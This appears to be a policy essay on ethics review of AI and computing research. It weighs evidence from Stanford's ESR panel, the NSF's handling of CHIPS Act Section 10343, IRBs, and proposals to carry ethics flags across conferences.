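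In the first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. It asked all six large teams and ten of the small ones to respond, and eventually supported every project. One large team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, who would be represented in the data, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing whether they worked for diverse groups of students.

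Another team wanted to detect stress at work with noninvasive sensors, which an oppressive employer might misuse. The panel asked for specific design features to address this risk. After a meeting and further correspondence, the researchers promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this promise, which may influence other engineers but is mostly about the papers' wording. Researchers may not change a design even when review comes early enough for them to do so.

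### What the Stanford researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 15 of the 26 who answered (58%) said the process had influenced the design of their project. Four of the six who had gone back and forth with the panel at its request (67%) said the same. Nobody refused to take part again, though about eight would do it only if they had to.

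The interviews are more informative, because the interviewers asked what had changed. Of 16 researchers, four could name something concrete, and two of those described significant changes. One engineering team studying people's well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question. Six more were too early in their projects to say but expected the process to influence their work. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said it might have changed something, but the panel's concern was about data the team had already collected, so even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

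The 25% at Stanford (four out of 16) and the 17% at ICLR aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on what researchers said about themselves soon after getting a grant and the second on differences between two versions of a paper. The Stanford study also has no control group. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied because the review attracted them. Researchers may have been polite about a process their own colleagues ran, though the team used outside interviewers to reduce that problem.

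The study offers stronger evidence about why researchers so seldom deal with consequences unprompted. Nishi and colleagues cite work by Do and colleagues (2023) that distinguishes unintended consequences from unanticipated ones and stresses that researchers are responsible for those they could have foreseen. The Stanford interviews suggest that many researchers had never had an occasion to try to foresee them. Ninety-two percent had not been through any other structured ethics review. Most said they thought about research ethics often or increasingly, but when the interviewers asked what they meant, only three named an issue outside an IRB's remit, and none of the three was an engineer.

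Having to write the statement prompted some researchers to think about how their work could be misused. One engineer described a team deciding to spend two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. On 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised at least one issue that the applicants had left out. Some of those issues may not have been very important. A medical researcher complained that the panel was little help with the hard part, which was deciding how much a particular concern mattered.

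By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias had come up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required a one-page statement from everyone who applied by the August deadline, and listed the ESR panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

The most persuasive case from those years is a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While preparing the statement, the researchers realized that someone could use the tool to develop poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor who used it, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for advice. The panel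 then began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A conference reviewer who noticed the same danger could have asked for a paragraph about it, but only after the tool had been built.

### The requirement Congress ordered

Stanford's panel covers one university, but the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computing research, could apply the same idea across the country, and Congress has told it to. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the NSF until 9 August 2024 to revise its instructions to applicants. Proposals would have to include ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable", and the NSF would have to evaluate them during its review.

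Applicants may either describe foreseeable risks and a plan to reduce them, or simply assert that no such risks are apparent. Many would probably choose the second option, which resembles ICML's ready-made sentence. The considerations affect the award only as far as the director thinks necessary.

The NSF judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their scientific merit. But as Prunkl and colleagues observed, funders tend to word such criteria in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

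Eighteen days after the August 2024 deadline, the NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), asking the public how to carry out the section. Respondents disagreed about who should judge the risks. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology argued, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, that NSF reviewers are chosen for their knowledge of a scientific field and may not be able to assess ethical or security concerns. It wanted a uniform process outside the scientific review. The Stanford group, which had run a separate process since 2020, thought it might take the NSF less time to add one or two suitable people to its existing panels. Stanford's advice is more practical for such a large agency, but an ethicist on a panel of chemists may have little effect on the result.

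The foundation may never have put the requirement into its instructions, though it has carried out other parts of the same law. In a December 2025 supplement to its rulebook, NSF added the Act's restriction on funding universities that have agreements with China-backed Confucius Institutes. In a July 2026 presentation on the guidance that will replace the rulebook, NSF (2026) described plainer language and easier navigation but did not mention ethics. The presentation is only an outline, so the draft could still include the requirement. The foundation hopes to issue the final version in early to mid fiscal year 2027, more than two years after the date Congress set.

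### Do IRBs do any better?

The IRB seems to be the system that works, because it acts before the study begins and researchers can't ignore it. Researchers must also ask the board to amend the protocol if they change an approved design, whereas an ICLR author can drop a concession as soon as the paper is rejected.

Those are good reasons to expect an effect, but as of 2023 the responsible federal offices had not measured whether there was one. Counting refusals would not be enough, because boards rarely refuse a study outright and can have much of their effect by asking for changes.

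A university could measure those changes by comparing each protocol as the researcher first submitted it with the version its board approved, and coding the differences as wording, procedures or methods, as Nishi and colleagues did for ICLR. Many of the changes would probably be to the consent form. Even a large number would show only that the board had altered the plans. Finding out whether it had made participants safer would require a comparison with similar studies that no board had reviewed, and there should be none where the Common Rule requires approval.

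### Proposed fixes and their costs

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that an ethics flag should follow a paper to the next conference it is submitted to. Authors would confidentially disclose the flag, its category, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to reassess the concern, and could reach a different view. The technical reviewers and area chairs would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or where it took place.

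This would weaken the incentive to wait for more favorable reviewers. But careless flags would be passed on too, and a paper's authors might have to answer the same one several times. Conferences could avoid that by passing on only the flags that an ethics reviewer had confirmed, but they would then have to review every flagged paper, including those they were about to reject. For ICLR in 2026, that would have meant up to 1,100 papers. The rule would also be hard to enforce. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so other conferences would struggle to catch authors who didn't disclose an earlier flag, while those who did would get extra scrutiny.

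Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper, so that reviewers can comment on data collection and experimental design. Of their proposals, this is the closest to an IRB. A compulsory step would also reach the researchers who ignored the early advice a security conference once offered.

Scale is an obstacle to reviewing projects this early at a conference. Stanford's panel reviewed about 160 proposals in its first five years, about 32 a year, with at least two professors reading each. NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track papers in 2025, more than 600 times Stanford's yearly number. A conference also can't tell when a project began, so researchers could run the experiment first and fill in the early form afterwards. Stanford partly avoids this problem because researchers generally need the money before they can do the work.

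An easier change would be to match reviewers to papers better. One interviewed author thought computer science reviewers had focused on one aspect of the project and missed the larger picture. Authors who think a reviewer has misunderstood them are unlikely to redesign a study. Conferences could copy Stanford's practice of pairing a reviewer from the field with one from outside it, at least for the papers they send to ethics review.

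Grant conditions do not apply to researchers whose employers fund their work, which includes nearly everyone at the big AI labs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could instead tie review to other resources they allocate, such as permission to hire staff or take on interns. Computing time could also be used this way, since AI researchers can do little without it. A lab could withhold it from a project until a panel had discussed the project's risks with the team. The panel would need some independence from the managers who want the results.
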